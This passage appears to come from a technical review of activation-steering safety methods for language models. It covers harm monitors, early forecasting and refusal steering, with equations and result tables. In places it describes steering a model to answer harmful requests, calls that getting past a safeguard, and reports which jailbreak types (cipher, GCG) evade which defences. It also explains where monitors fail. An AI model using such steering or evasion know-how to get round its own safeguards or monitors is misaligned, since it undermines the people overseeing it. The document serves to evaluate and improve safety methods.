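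*Predict, Don't React* (2026) explicitly trains its monitor, StreamGuard, to estimate the expected harm of plausible continuations from the text so far. The paper argues against giving every token the full answer's label, because words like "The" then count as unsafe whenever they open an unsafe answer. This objection is stronger when training data are scarce, since with enough data a network trained on those labels can still learn how often an opening leads to harm.

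Another problem is that the formula z_{t+1} = f(z_t + u_t) treats a correction at layer 20 as carrying over smoothly to the next state. In a transformer, the next token's layer-20 state depends on the tokens so far and on the outputs of layers below 20. The correction doesn't affect those outputs, so it can reach that state only by changing which token the model picks. A correction too weak to change the token leaves the next layer-20 state unchanged, although it alters what the higher layers store for later tokens. This may be another reason why the tuning favoured large corrections.

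The value function also learns only from unsteered answers. It can forecast how the model would continue from a state it reaches by itself, but the filter uses it to rank artificial states, some with a larger norm than any in the training data. RE-Control relies on the same kind of forecast. Kong and colleagues stop after one round of learning because further rounds would take the model further from its original behaviour. That reasoning suits small pushes better than BRT-Align's larger ones.

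In these experiments, BRT-Align learns to avoid only offensive language, and the classifier can easily miss other harms, such as polite instructions for a crime. Results on UltraSafety, a set of 3,000 jailbreak prompts, suggest that it misses many. The classifier counted only 0.4% to 4.1% of the five models' unsteered answers as unsafe, including 0.8% for Falcon-7B, which its developers released without safety training.

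The classifier can also flag harmless text. In one of Karnik and Bansal's examples, gpt-oss-20b is asked how a swear word is used. The unsteered model explained the grammar, while the steered model replied that profanity is inappropriate. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their focus on offensive language is narrow and point out that the method would work with any classifier.

### Detection

The table below gives the share of Llama2-7B's answers that each monitor classified correctly:

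| Monitor | Unsafe answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, final-score rule | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| BRT-Align, Bellman rule | 98.5% | 75.0% |

Only BRT-Align was useful as a monitor, because SaP flagged almost everything and RE-Control flagged nothing. But BRT-Align also flagged many harmless answers. On BeaverTails, 14% of Llama2-7B's answers were unsafe. If the rates in the table hold there, then among 1,000 answers the Bellman version would correctly flag 139 of 141 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 215 of 859 safe ones, so around 60% of its alarms would be false. Since the steering filter for Llama2-7B uses the same threshold, it would interfere with about a quarter of the harmless answers it is supposed to leave alone.

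RE-Control detected 0% of unsafe answers, but this result is little evidence for or against reachability. Karnik and Bansal trained RE-Control to predict the safety score at the end of the answer. Under greedy decoding, the exact solution to that problem is the final score at every token, which is also the target of the final-score version of BRT-Align. That version detected 96% of unsafe answers, so the difference must come from how the two networks were trained. RE-Control learns each value from its own estimate for the next token, which makes it easier for training to settle on a poor solution. The Bellman version of BRT-Align learns in a similar way, but its training started from the trained final-score network. Karnik and Bansal don't mention a similar starting point for RE-Control.

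### How early does the warning come?

Karnik and Bansal report that the Bellman version anticipates harmful answers 7 to 10 tokens in advance. Their evidence is the position of the first flag, which averaged 7.4 to 12.3 tokens into the answer across the five models, compared with 10.1 to 28.9 for the final-score version. These positions are counted from the start of the answer, so they don't measure how far ahead of the harmful text the flag comes. A first flag at token 8 comes 40 tokens before an insult at token 48, but after one at token 5.

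A monitor can also flag unsafe answers earlier by flagging too many answers. One that flagged every answer at the first token would have the earliest possible flag position. On Llama2-7B, the Bellman version flagged unsafe answers about three tokens earlier than the final-score version, but it raised more false alarms.

In one of the paper's examples, a made-up news story about a footballer ends with an insult, and the monitor flags the text before the insult appears. This shows that early warning is possible, but not how often it happens. The paper gives no statistics on the gap between the first flag and the first offensive word, or on the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

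Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole answer, so a perfect forecast without a discount would flag an unsafe answer at its first state. *ForeSight* (2026) provides some evidence that early forecasting works in practice. Its method combines information from the hidden states of several layers, right after the first generated token, to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. However, the training and test data include only answers on which all the judge models agreed, and ambiguous cases are probably harder to forecast.

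A monitor that fires this early may be detecting a provocative prompt instead of predicting what the model will write. Fomin, David and LeVi raise this problem in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* for monitors meant to catch misbehaviour before it happens, and report negative results for three methods across three model families. BRT-Align's data cannot separate the two explanations, because greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt. A better test would sample many answers to the same prompt and check whether the forecast distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones.

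*AERIC* (2026) tries to deal with this through the monitor's design. One part predicts whether harmful text will begin within a short horizon. Another compares the path of the hidden states with safe behaviour on the same kind of prompt, so a provocative prompt alone should not trigger the monitor. The evaluation also limits false alarms to 10% of safe cases, which makes early warnings easier to interpret.

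### Did steering make the answers safer?

Karnik and Bansal first tested steering on prompts to which the unsteered model had given an unsafe answer. The table gives the share of these answers that became safe, averaged over BeaverTails, UltraSafety and RealToxicityPrompts and over five training runs:

| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final-score rule | BRT-Align, Bellman rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
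| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

The Bellman version did best on every model, but it beat the final-score version by a large margin only on Falcon-7B. On Ministral-8B, its three-point lead was much smaller than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 17 points for the Bellman version). Most of BRT-Align's success therefore doesn't depend on modelling the worst moment of an answer instead of its end.

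A test limited to would-be unsafe prompts has a blind spot. It counts every unsafe answer that becomes safe but cannot count safe answers that become unsafe. Karnik and Bansal also tested all prompts, in a single training run, which gives a less flattering picture:

| Model | Unsafe answers without steering | With BRT-Align (Bellman rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 9.9% | 4.1% |
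| Ministral-8B | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The share of unsafe answers fell by more than half on three models but only slightly on Falcon-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The figures for gpt-oss-20b are hard to reconcile with the earlier test. If BRT-Align had repaired 67% of the unsafe answers and left all other answers unchanged, about 0.6% would still have been unsafe. Uneven success across the three datasets could raise this to about 1.1%, but the measured share was 1.7%. Unless this training run was unusually poor, steering probably made some harmless answers offensive.

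RE-Control's results on the same model also suggest this. It made 40% of the unsafe answers safe, but with it 2.0% of all answers were unsafe, slightly more than without steering. SaP's figures are almost the same. One explanation is that many of gpt-oss-20b's answers were borderline, so almost any disturbance could make them safe or unsafe. If so, some of BRT-Align's repairs may be due more to the disturbance than to the forecast. Random pushes of the same length would be a good control, but Karnik and Bansal do not report one.

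The evaluation also favours BRT-Align in other ways. The same classifier supplied the training scores and rated the steered answers, so an answer could count as safe without making sense. In one example, Llama2-7B turned a sentence about a victim of sexual violence into one about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal also chose the steering settings on the BeaverTails test set, one of the three datasets in the results, though they tuned RE-Control the same way. No one seems to have independently replicated BRT-Align.

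BRT-Align's clearest practical advantage over the two older methods is speed. It only runs a small network on a set of samples, while SaP and RE-Control repeatedly compute gradients. The Bellman version took 0.8 to 2.4 seconds per answer, depending on the model. It was 1.1 to 2.1 times as fast as SaP and 3.3 to 6.3 times as fast as RE-Control, which used 80 to 200 gradient steps per token in this comparison. Karnik and Bansal give no times for the unsteered models, so it is unclear how much time BRT-Align adds. In Kong and colleagues' own tests, RE-Control increased total running time on Vicuna-7B from 0.60 to 0.85 hours, while an alternative that steers by scoring candidate tokens took 32 hours.

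### Forecasting what can still be avoided

Most later monitors leave correction to others or treat it as a side issue. *ForeSight*, for example, includes only a small trial in which the model resamples its answer after a bad forecast, which the paper calls a sanity check. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, go further and train a forecast and a recovery policy together. They work with AI agents, which take actions such as buying goods or steering a car, and define failure by the consequences of those actions instead of the agent's words. For a shopping agent, ℓ could be the user's bank balance minus the monthly cost of living.

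Their value function assumes the best possible future corrections:

V(z) = the maximum over policies of the minimum over time of ℓ

This is the smaller tube from control theory, and it lets a filter intervene much later. Suppose a user's balance is $500 above the required minimum, and an agent plans three purchases of $200 each. A forecast that assumes no intervention would flag the plan before the first purchase, because the third would take the balance $100 below the minimum. Pandya and colleagues' filter would allow the first two purchases, since the agent could still stop after them, and block only the third.

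A filter must practice intervening to learn such a forecast. Pandya and colleagues train one with reinforcement learning in simulations of driving, online shopping, and advising a human driver. They report that it detected risks more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, without reducing task performance. The filter reads text and replaces the agent's proposed action, so it does not need access to the agent's hidden states, and the same filter can protect different models.

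Simulated driving and shopping are easier to score than open-ended conversation. A collision or an empty account is a clear failure, whereas any harm from a chatbot's answer may come long after the conversation ends. The correction is also no less restrictive than BRT-Align's. Pandya and colleagues' filter replaces a rejected action with the recovery policy's choice even when a smaller change would be enough, although they describe safety filters as "minimally" modifying risky actions.

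## Other ways to measure how small a change is

The corrections described so far measure a change by its length, whether Euclidean, L1 or the radius of a search. Length is easy to compute, but language models are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. One change may barely affect the next token's probabilities, while another of the same length may turn the text into nonsense.

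A different measure leads to a different best correction. Suppose a push θ costs θᵀMθ, where M is a positive definite matrix that makes some directions more expensive than others. The cheapest push that raises a probe's score wᵀx by ρ is then

θ = ρM⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w)

If M is the identity matrix, the smallest change is LiSeCo's perpendicular push. Any other M tilts the push toward directions that M penalizes less, and several recent methods differ mainly in how they obtain M.

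### Collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, base the cost on how a model ordinarily uses its hidden states. They treat each meaningful property of a text as a direction f, called a feature. Steering from h to x changes the reading on that feature by fᵀ(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all features gives what they call collateral damage:

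(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Ideally, Σ would be the average of ffᵀ over all features. Nobody has a complete list of features, so the COAST method uses the average of hhᵀ over the hidden states of 100,000 tokens of web text. A change of a given length then counts as larger if it is in a direction where ordinary hidden states have large components.

Suppose the target direction is d = (1, 0), and Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 off it, so the two coordinates usually have the same sign. The push v = (1, 0) gives vᵀΣv = 1. The push v = (1, −0.8) moves the hidden state just as far along d and is 28% longer, but it gives vᵀΣv = 0.36, the smallest value possible for that distance along d.

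The push that is smaller by COAST's measure also leads to a more unusual state. Statisticians usually measure how unusual a displacement is with Σ⁻¹ instead of Σ. By that measure, (1, −0.8) has size 8.1, (1, 0) has size 2.8, and (1, 0.8) has size 1. COAST's measure makes sense if later layers are most sensitive to the directions that ordinary states use most. The inverse makes sense if the main danger is moving a state into a region that the model's training didn't cover. Both assumptions are plausible, but here they favour opposite changes to the second coordinate.

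### A search along a line of latitude

COAST also keeps the length of the hidden state fixed. It scales h and d to length 1 and solves

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = α

where α is the desired alignment with d. Afterwards, it restores the original length. On a globe with d at the north pole, the permitted states form a line of latitude. COAST first travels straight north or south to the right latitude, which takes it to

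αd + √(1 − α²) · h⊥/‖h⊥‖

where h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to d. This is the nearest permitted state by ordinary distance. COAST then moves along the latitude in the direction that reduces collateral damage fastest.

For example, let h = (0, 1, 0), d = (1, 0, 0) and α = 0.6, and let Σ have ones on the diagonal, 0.8 between the first and third coordinates, and zeros elsewhere. The nearest permitted state is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and its damage is 0.40. Moving about 26 degrees along the latitude, to (0.6, 0.72, −0.35), lowers the damage to about 0.23.

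Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised continuous search from this starting point reaches the global minimum. In their experiments, COAST takes a single step, so the theorem does not guarantee a minimal result.

COAST also adapts α to each state by multiplying it by the size of the state's current alignment with d. A state with no component along d therefore needs no change in alignment, and no state ends up with a larger component along d than it had. This limits interference with unrelated text, but COAST has no trigger and is not least-restrictive.

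### Does lower damage mean better text?

On Qwen2.5-14B, Nguyen and colleagues found correlations stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy on six benchmarks, using data points from COAST and vector addition at different strengths. Damage rises and accuracy usually falls as steering gets stronger, so plain distance might have correlated about as well. The test supports using collateral damage as a warning sign of lost accuracy, but doesn't show that it is a better measure than distance.

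The steering experiments tested whether models could be made to answer harmful requests, so "success" means getting past a safeguard. COAST was up to 20 percentage points more accurate on the benchmarks than vector addition at the same success rate. Its success rate was up to 30 points higher than that of Angular Steering, a rotation method. Part of this second difference may be because COAST used a separate direction at each place it intervened, while Angular Steering used one direction throughout.

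A better comparison is with spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp, which stops at COAST's starting point. Both methods keep the length fixed and use the same directions and adapted α. The table shows averages over a range of strengths:

| Model | Success: Slerp | Success: COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
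| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The differences are small and mixed, so COAST's advantage over vector addition probably comes more from what it shares with Slerp than from Σ. A longer search might help but would take more time. With one step, COAST generates text 0.9% to 4.0% more slowly than the unsteered model.

### What a rotation keeps

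Slerp and Angular Steering both rotate a hidden state instead of adding to it. Slerp turns the state toward a target direction along the shortest arc. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates it within a fixed two-dimensional plane and leaves its components perpendicular to that plane unchanged. With a suitable angle, such a rotation can change the state's direction in the same way as addition or ablation.

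Keeping the hidden state's length fixed is useful because each layer adds its output to the state. If steering makes the state ten times as long, later layers' outputs of the usual size can hardly change its direction, while if steering makes it very short, those outputs dominate. *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that Angular Steering's implementation does not always preserve the length, and that correcting this makes steering more effective.

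A rotation can still be a large change, even though it keeps the state's length fixed. Rotating a state of length L by an angle φ moves it a distance of 2L·sin(φ/2), which is L at 60 degrees and 2L at 180 degrees.

Direction also seems to carry most of the information that matters for steering. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on seven models and four concept datasets. Probes that read only a state's direction did nearly as well as those that read the whole state, while those that read only its length were close to chance. A rotation, which changes direction but keeps length, therefore changes the more informative part of the state. But the study also found that length matters for steering, and it questions whether a method should always keep length fixed.

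### The least change to a whole distribution

Some methods choose one rule for a whole distribution of states and minimise the average squared change. The simplest requirement is that the mean of the unsafe states should move to the mean of the safe ones. The best rule is then

x' = x + (μ_safe − μ_unsafe)

Ordinary activation addition with α = 1 adds the same steering vector to every unsafe state. If the requirement concerns only the mean of the unsafe states, no other rule that meets it can have a smaller average squared change, because the average squared length of a set of moves is never less than the squared length of their average. Adding a fixed vector also preserves the differences between those states, but the formula doesn't restrict it to unsafe states, so a developer could apply it to safe ones too.

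Singh and colleagues, who derived this result for steering in 2024, also gave a rule that matches the spread of the safe states. For one coordinate, it is

x' = μ_safe + (σ_safe/σ_unsafe)(x − μ_unsafe)

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the unsafe states have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the safe ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A state at −2 moves to 1, and a state at −3 moves to 0.5. The rule preserves the order of the states. For bell-shaped distributions, it is also the optimal transport map, meaning the way of turning one distribution into the other with the least average squared movement. Linear-AcT, another 2024 method, applies a map of this kind to each coordinate separately.

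Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, has a different aim. It removes a concept so thoroughly that no linear classifier can detect it better than by always giving the same answer. For a concept with two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic, the formula is

x' = x − δ · [δᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)] / (δᵀC⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and C is the covariance of all the states. The overall mean stays fixed, and the two class means move onto it. Among affine rules that achieve this erasure, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change.

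Unlike directional ablation, LEACE takes into account what the other coordinates predict. Let μ = (0, 0) and δ = (1, 0), and let C be the matrix from the first COAST example. Ablation changes the state (0.8, 1) to (0, 1). LEACE leaves it unchanged, because a second coordinate of 1 predicts a first coordinate of 0.8.

All three rules have a drawback for a safety filter, which is that some individual changes can be large even when the average change is small. None of the rules includes a trigger, meaning a condition for when to apply it. Complete erasure may even be counterproductive, because a model may need to recognise toxicity in a request to refuse it.

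### The least effort across all layers

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, return to a problem that LiSeCo simplifies by treating each layer separately. Their method, A-LQR, plans corrections for all the layers together. It adapts the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool in control engineering, which minimises

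the sum over layers of δz_kᵀQδz_k + u_kᵀRu_k

Here δz_k is the deviation of the state at layer k from its target, and u_k is the correction. The matrices Q and R weight the penalties on the deviation and the correction, respectively, and can vary by layer. The last layer has only a deviation penalty.

To plan ahead, the method needs to know how a deviation at one layer affects the next. It uses the layer's Jacobian A_k, a matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input:

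δz_{k+1} ≈ A_kδz_k + u_k

The method then works backward from the last layer to compute a matrix K_k for each layer, which turns deviations into corrections. For example, suppose the state is one number with a deviation of −1, and the next layer doubles the deviation. If deviations and corrections have equal weight, the best correction u minimises (−2 + u)² + u², which gives u = 1 and leaves a deviation of −1. If corrections have a tenth of the weight, u is about 1.82 and the remaining deviation is only −0.18. The method therefore balances safety against the size of the correction, while LiSeCo has to meet its safety condition however large the correction must be.

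The rule for steering is

u_k = (β_k − v_kᵀz_k)K_kv_k

where v_k is a unit vector pointing from the mean of the toxic states to the mean of the harmless ones. The target β_k is the distance between those means, multiplied by a strength that the operator chooses. Since K_kv_k does not depend on the current state, A-LQR amounts to adding a fixed vector at each layer, with a strength that depends on one dot product. LiSeCo's correction has the same form when its trigger fires, but pushes along the probe's own weights.

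A-LQR steers v_kᵀz_k toward a target value, β_k, instead of only keeping the state out of a toxic region. If a harmless state already has v_kᵀz_k above β_k, the term β_k − v_kᵀz_k is negative, and the rule pushes the state back toward the toxic side. Replacing that term with max(0, β_k − v_kᵀz_k) would leave such states alone and make the method least-restrictive.

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on the deviation at layer k:

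‖δz_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_{k,1}‖‖δz_1‖ + Σ_{i<k} ‖Φ_{k,i+1}‖(‖ε_i‖ + ½L_i‖δz_i‖²)

The matrices Φ describe how deviations pass through the corrected layers. The term ε_i accounts for the average states not forming an exact path through the model, and L_i accounts for the curvature that a linear approximation misses. If the corrected layers shrink deviations quickly enough, the errors do not build up.

The bound does not cover text. It applies to a controller that reacts to the whole deviation from a reference path, while the steering rule reacts only to the part along v_k. Skifstad and colleagues also estimated L_i from sampled runs, so a rarer state could exceed their estimate.

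Computing new Jacobians for every token would be too slow, so A-LQR reuses one set. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between the main directions of Jacobians from different prompts reached about 0.8 out of 1 in early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, where many steering methods act.

### Did planning ahead help?

Skifstad and colleagues tested A-LQR on 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, repeated five times. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. "Mean shift" is the first of the distribution rules above, and S-PID is a controller that uses A-LQR's targets without looking ahead.

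| Model | No steering | Mean shift | Linear-AcT | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (8.95) | 0.50 (8.70) | 0.92 (8.77) | 0.80 (11.68) | 0.18 (12.26) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.74) | 0.72 (7.92) | 1.04 (7.46) | 0.66 (8.10) | 0.12 (8.35) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.30) | 3.64 (10.03) | 0.78 (8.94) | 0.60 (8.17) | 0.12 (9.01) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 (7.65) | – | 2.44 (7.58) | 2.32 (6.66) | 1.12 (7.89) |

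A-LQR produced the least toxic text on all four models, but it also had the highest perplexity in the table on three of them. On Gemma-2-2B, the mean shift removed most of the toxicity without raising perplexity. If the goal is the gentlest correction that works, the mean shift is arguably the better choice for that model.

The comparison with S-PID is the best test of planning. On Llama-3.2-1B, both controllers cut toxicity to 0.04%, but perplexity was 11.9 with A-LQR and 192 with S-PID. The advantage was less clear on the larger models, where A-LQR removed more toxicity but usually made the text slightly less fluent. These results describe the text rather than the total size of the corrections, so they are only indirect evidence that A-LQR needs smaller corrections overall.

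A-LQR had little effect on general knowledge when used to reduce toxicity, but a larger effect when used to make answers more truthful. On Qwen-2.5-32B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55.3 to 84.7, while accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 82.8% to 75.4%.

### Measuring the change in the output

A more direct approach is to measure how a push changes the model's token probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

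KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i with and without steering. It is zero if steering changes nothing. For a small push u to the last hidden state, it is approximately ½uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The quantity uᵀFu is the variance of the changes in the token scores, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, both equally likely. A push that raises both scores by 1 has no effect, and its estimated divergence is zero. A push that raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1 has an estimated divergence of 0.5, while the true divergence is 0.33. If each score changes by 4 instead, the estimate is 8 and the true value is 0.69. The approximation is useful for small pushes but can be far off for large ones.

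Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use this cost in a method called MISVO. It searches for pushes that raise a reward, such as a rating of the answer's quality, and subtracts a penalty based on F. They measured both the length of the pushes and the resulting KL divergence on 100 prompts, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters:

| Method | Combined length of pushes | KL divergence | Reward |
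|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 475 | 162 | 9.31 |
| MISVO | 340 | 47.5 | 9.60 |
| Penalty on length | 48 | 0.9 | 8.39 |
| AISP, an earlier method | 2,632 | 304 | 9.28 |

MISVO's pushes were 28% shorter than those without a penalty, but their KL divergence was 71% lower. AISP's pushes were 5.5 times as long as the unpenalised ones, but had less than twice the divergence. Length is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the output. The variant with a penalty on length changed the output least, but its reward was lower than the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 unsteered answers. Its penalty may have been too strong, so the table does not show which penalty gives the best trade-off.

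MISVO has no trigger, so it is not a safety filter, and it samples 256 answers per prompt on this model to find its pushes. Entesari and colleagues measured the divergence along unsteered answers, so the figures miss part of steering's effect on later tokens.

### Carrying the measure back to earlier layers

Most steering methods act well before the last hidden state. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, therefore carry the same measure back to earlier layers. If J is the Jacobian of all the layers between the push and the output, the cost matrix becomes

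G = JᵀFJ

Replacing M with G in the formula at the start of this section gives the push with the smallest estimated KL divergence for a given change in a concept. G is nearly zero in many directions, so Wang and colleagues add a small term to it before inverting.

In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model small enough for exact calculation, the strongest directions affected the output over a million times as much as the weak ones. The effective number of directions was 2–17% of the total, depending on the layer. A long push along a weak direction can therefore affect the next token much less than a short push along a strong one.

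Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on changing verb forms, such as "run" to "runs". They compared methods at the same change in the probability of the intended form and measured unwanted change as the KL divergence among all other tokens. Replacing G with the identity matrix and changing nothing else typically made the unwanted change 1.30 times as large on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 times on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times on Qwen3-8B. Singh and colleagues' distribution-based steering caused about two to three times as much unwanted change as FishBack. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, using G was not significantly better than using plain distance.

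These results are the clearest evidence that plain distance is the wrong measure, though using it makes results only moderately worse. They come from single-word grammar, where one can list the tokens that should change, but no such list exists for toxicity or dangerous advice. Turning a harmful answer into a refusal also requires a substantial change to the output, and KL divergence does not distinguish that change from damage.

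FishBack is expensive too. On the larger models, each correction takes a few hundred partial runs through the network, compared with one dot product per layer for LiSeCo. A trigger could make this affordable. One could put G into LiSeCo's formula, giving

θ = (b − wᵀx)G⁻¹w / (wᵀG⁻¹w)

and compute it only for the tokens that need correcting. This would combine a least-restrictive trigger with a correction that is minimal in its estimated effect on the next token, though probably not on the whole answer.

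Some methods that use output probabilities need less computation. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses a bound on KL divergence to set the strength of a fixed steering vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* calculates how improbable the finished text is under the unsteered model, averaged per token. This can show when many small changes have added up to unusual text, but only after the model has written it.

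### Unnatural states

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces hidden states that no prompt can produce, meaning that exceptions have probability zero under the paper's assumptions about how the model's weights arise. One theorem covers random steering vectors and another covers difference-of-means vectors. A third shows that even a vector chosen to match some prompt's hidden state at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

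Steering will almost always move a hidden state to a point that no prompt produces, because prompts are discrete. There are only countably many of them, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The same argument suggests that corrections that depend on the state, such as LiSeCo's, would also miss these points, although the theorems cover only fixed vectors.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from the hidden states of three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm worked on unsteered states but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they usually recovered the original prompt. Steering had moved the states away from the original prompt's states, but not close to those of another prompt.

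Steering can create an unnatural state without damaging the output. For example, a push at the last layer that raises every token's score equally produces an unnatural state but leaves the probabilities exactly the same. The theorem applies to a push of any size, whether one billionth or 100, so it cannot be used to distinguish gentle corrections from harsh ones.

A natural hidden state also doesn't guarantee good output. Replacing a hidden state with one from an unrelated prompt could ruin an answer, even though the replacement is natural by itself. When an unsteered model gives a harmful answer, all of its hidden states are natural.

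Distance from natural states could still matter, especially for the filter, because probes and value functions are trained mostly on unsteered text. A useful test would measure how close steered states stay to natural ones and check whether this closeness predicts damage better than the length of the change or KL divergence does. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

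## Limiting which prompts and which parts of the state are changed

A designer can protect ordinary text by limiting where a steering change is applied, as well as by making the change smaller. Conditional Activation Steering, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer select prompts, Jailbreak Antidote selects coordinates of the hidden state, and CounterSteer selects a stretch of the input. The first three all use a refusal vector, a steering vector that makes the model more likely to decline a request.

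### A switch for the refusal vector

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, uses two vectors. The condition vector c detects a kind of prompt, and the refusal vector v changes the behaviour:

h' = h + αv if the score of h is past a threshold θ, and h' = h otherwise

The score is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which equals |cᵀh|/(‖c‖‖h‖). (In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection.) With c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5, the state (3, 4) scores 0.6 and gets the full push, while (2, 4) scores 0.45 and gets none. Every state that passes the threshold gets a push of the same length, whereas activation capping pushes a state near its floor only slightly.

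To find the condition vector c, Lee and colleagues paired each of 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, in 45 categories, with a harmless instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They took c to be the main direction of variation among the centred hidden states. They then used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether scores above or below that threshold count as harmful. For example, in the model Hermes 2 Pro, the gate fires when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048.

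On 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that were not in the training data, the share of refusals changed as follows:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Adding the same refusal vector without the gate made the models refuse harmless prompts too, so the gate makes the method selective. But the test was easy for a gate, because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and the harmful ones were mostly undisguised requests.

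*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reran CAST with its official code, notes that the code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. CAST therefore decides once per answer whether to steer, and it cannot start steering later if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer. BarrierSteer's trigger, by contrast, checks every token.

### Varying the strength

AdaSteer replaces the switch with a strength that depends on the prompt. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) measure a prompt's position along two directions. The rejection direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmful prompts that it refused. The harmfulness direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answered to harmless ones that it answered. The rule is

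h' = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c

where each strength is a straight-line function of the prompt's position along the matching direction. The further a prompt lies from refusal, the stronger the push λ_r toward refusal. The more harmless it looks, the stronger the push λ_c toward answering. Zhao and colleagues fit both lines to the strengths that were needed to change the model's response, then adjust them with a small set of jailbreaks.

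By the published formula, the two pushes lie on the same line. If d_r and d_h are the two directions, then v_r = d_r and

v_c = d_r(d_rᵀd_h)

The part in brackets is a single number, so v_c is a multiple of d_r. The harmfulness direction helps set the strength of the push but does not change its direction.

AdaSteer is not least-restrictive. It has no range of prompts that it leaves alone, and it deliberately pushes harmless ones toward an answer. This may explain why two of three models became less likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues compared it with CAST on seven kinds of jailbreak and two sets of such requests:

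| Model | Attacks blocked: no defence | CAST | AdaSteer | Harmless answered: no defence | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 63.4% | 91.9% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 42.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 34.1% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |

(The 44.6% is the average of the seven scores in the paper, which prints 38.1%.)

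CAST blocked none of the attacks that hid the request in a cipher, on any model, while AdaSteer blocked 75% to 88% of them. One would expect this of a gate trained on plain requests. But in some cases CAST also blocked fewer attacks than the undefended model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it blocked 68% of GCG attacks, which append an optimised string of characters, while the undefended model blocked 88%. A push toward refusal should not lower the block rate, so poor settings may explain part of CAST's weak results.

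### Steering in the null space

AlphaSteer tries to make the push vanish on harmless prompts without a threshold. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes the push from the state:

h' = h + λΔh

They want Δh to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. The derivation takes three steps.

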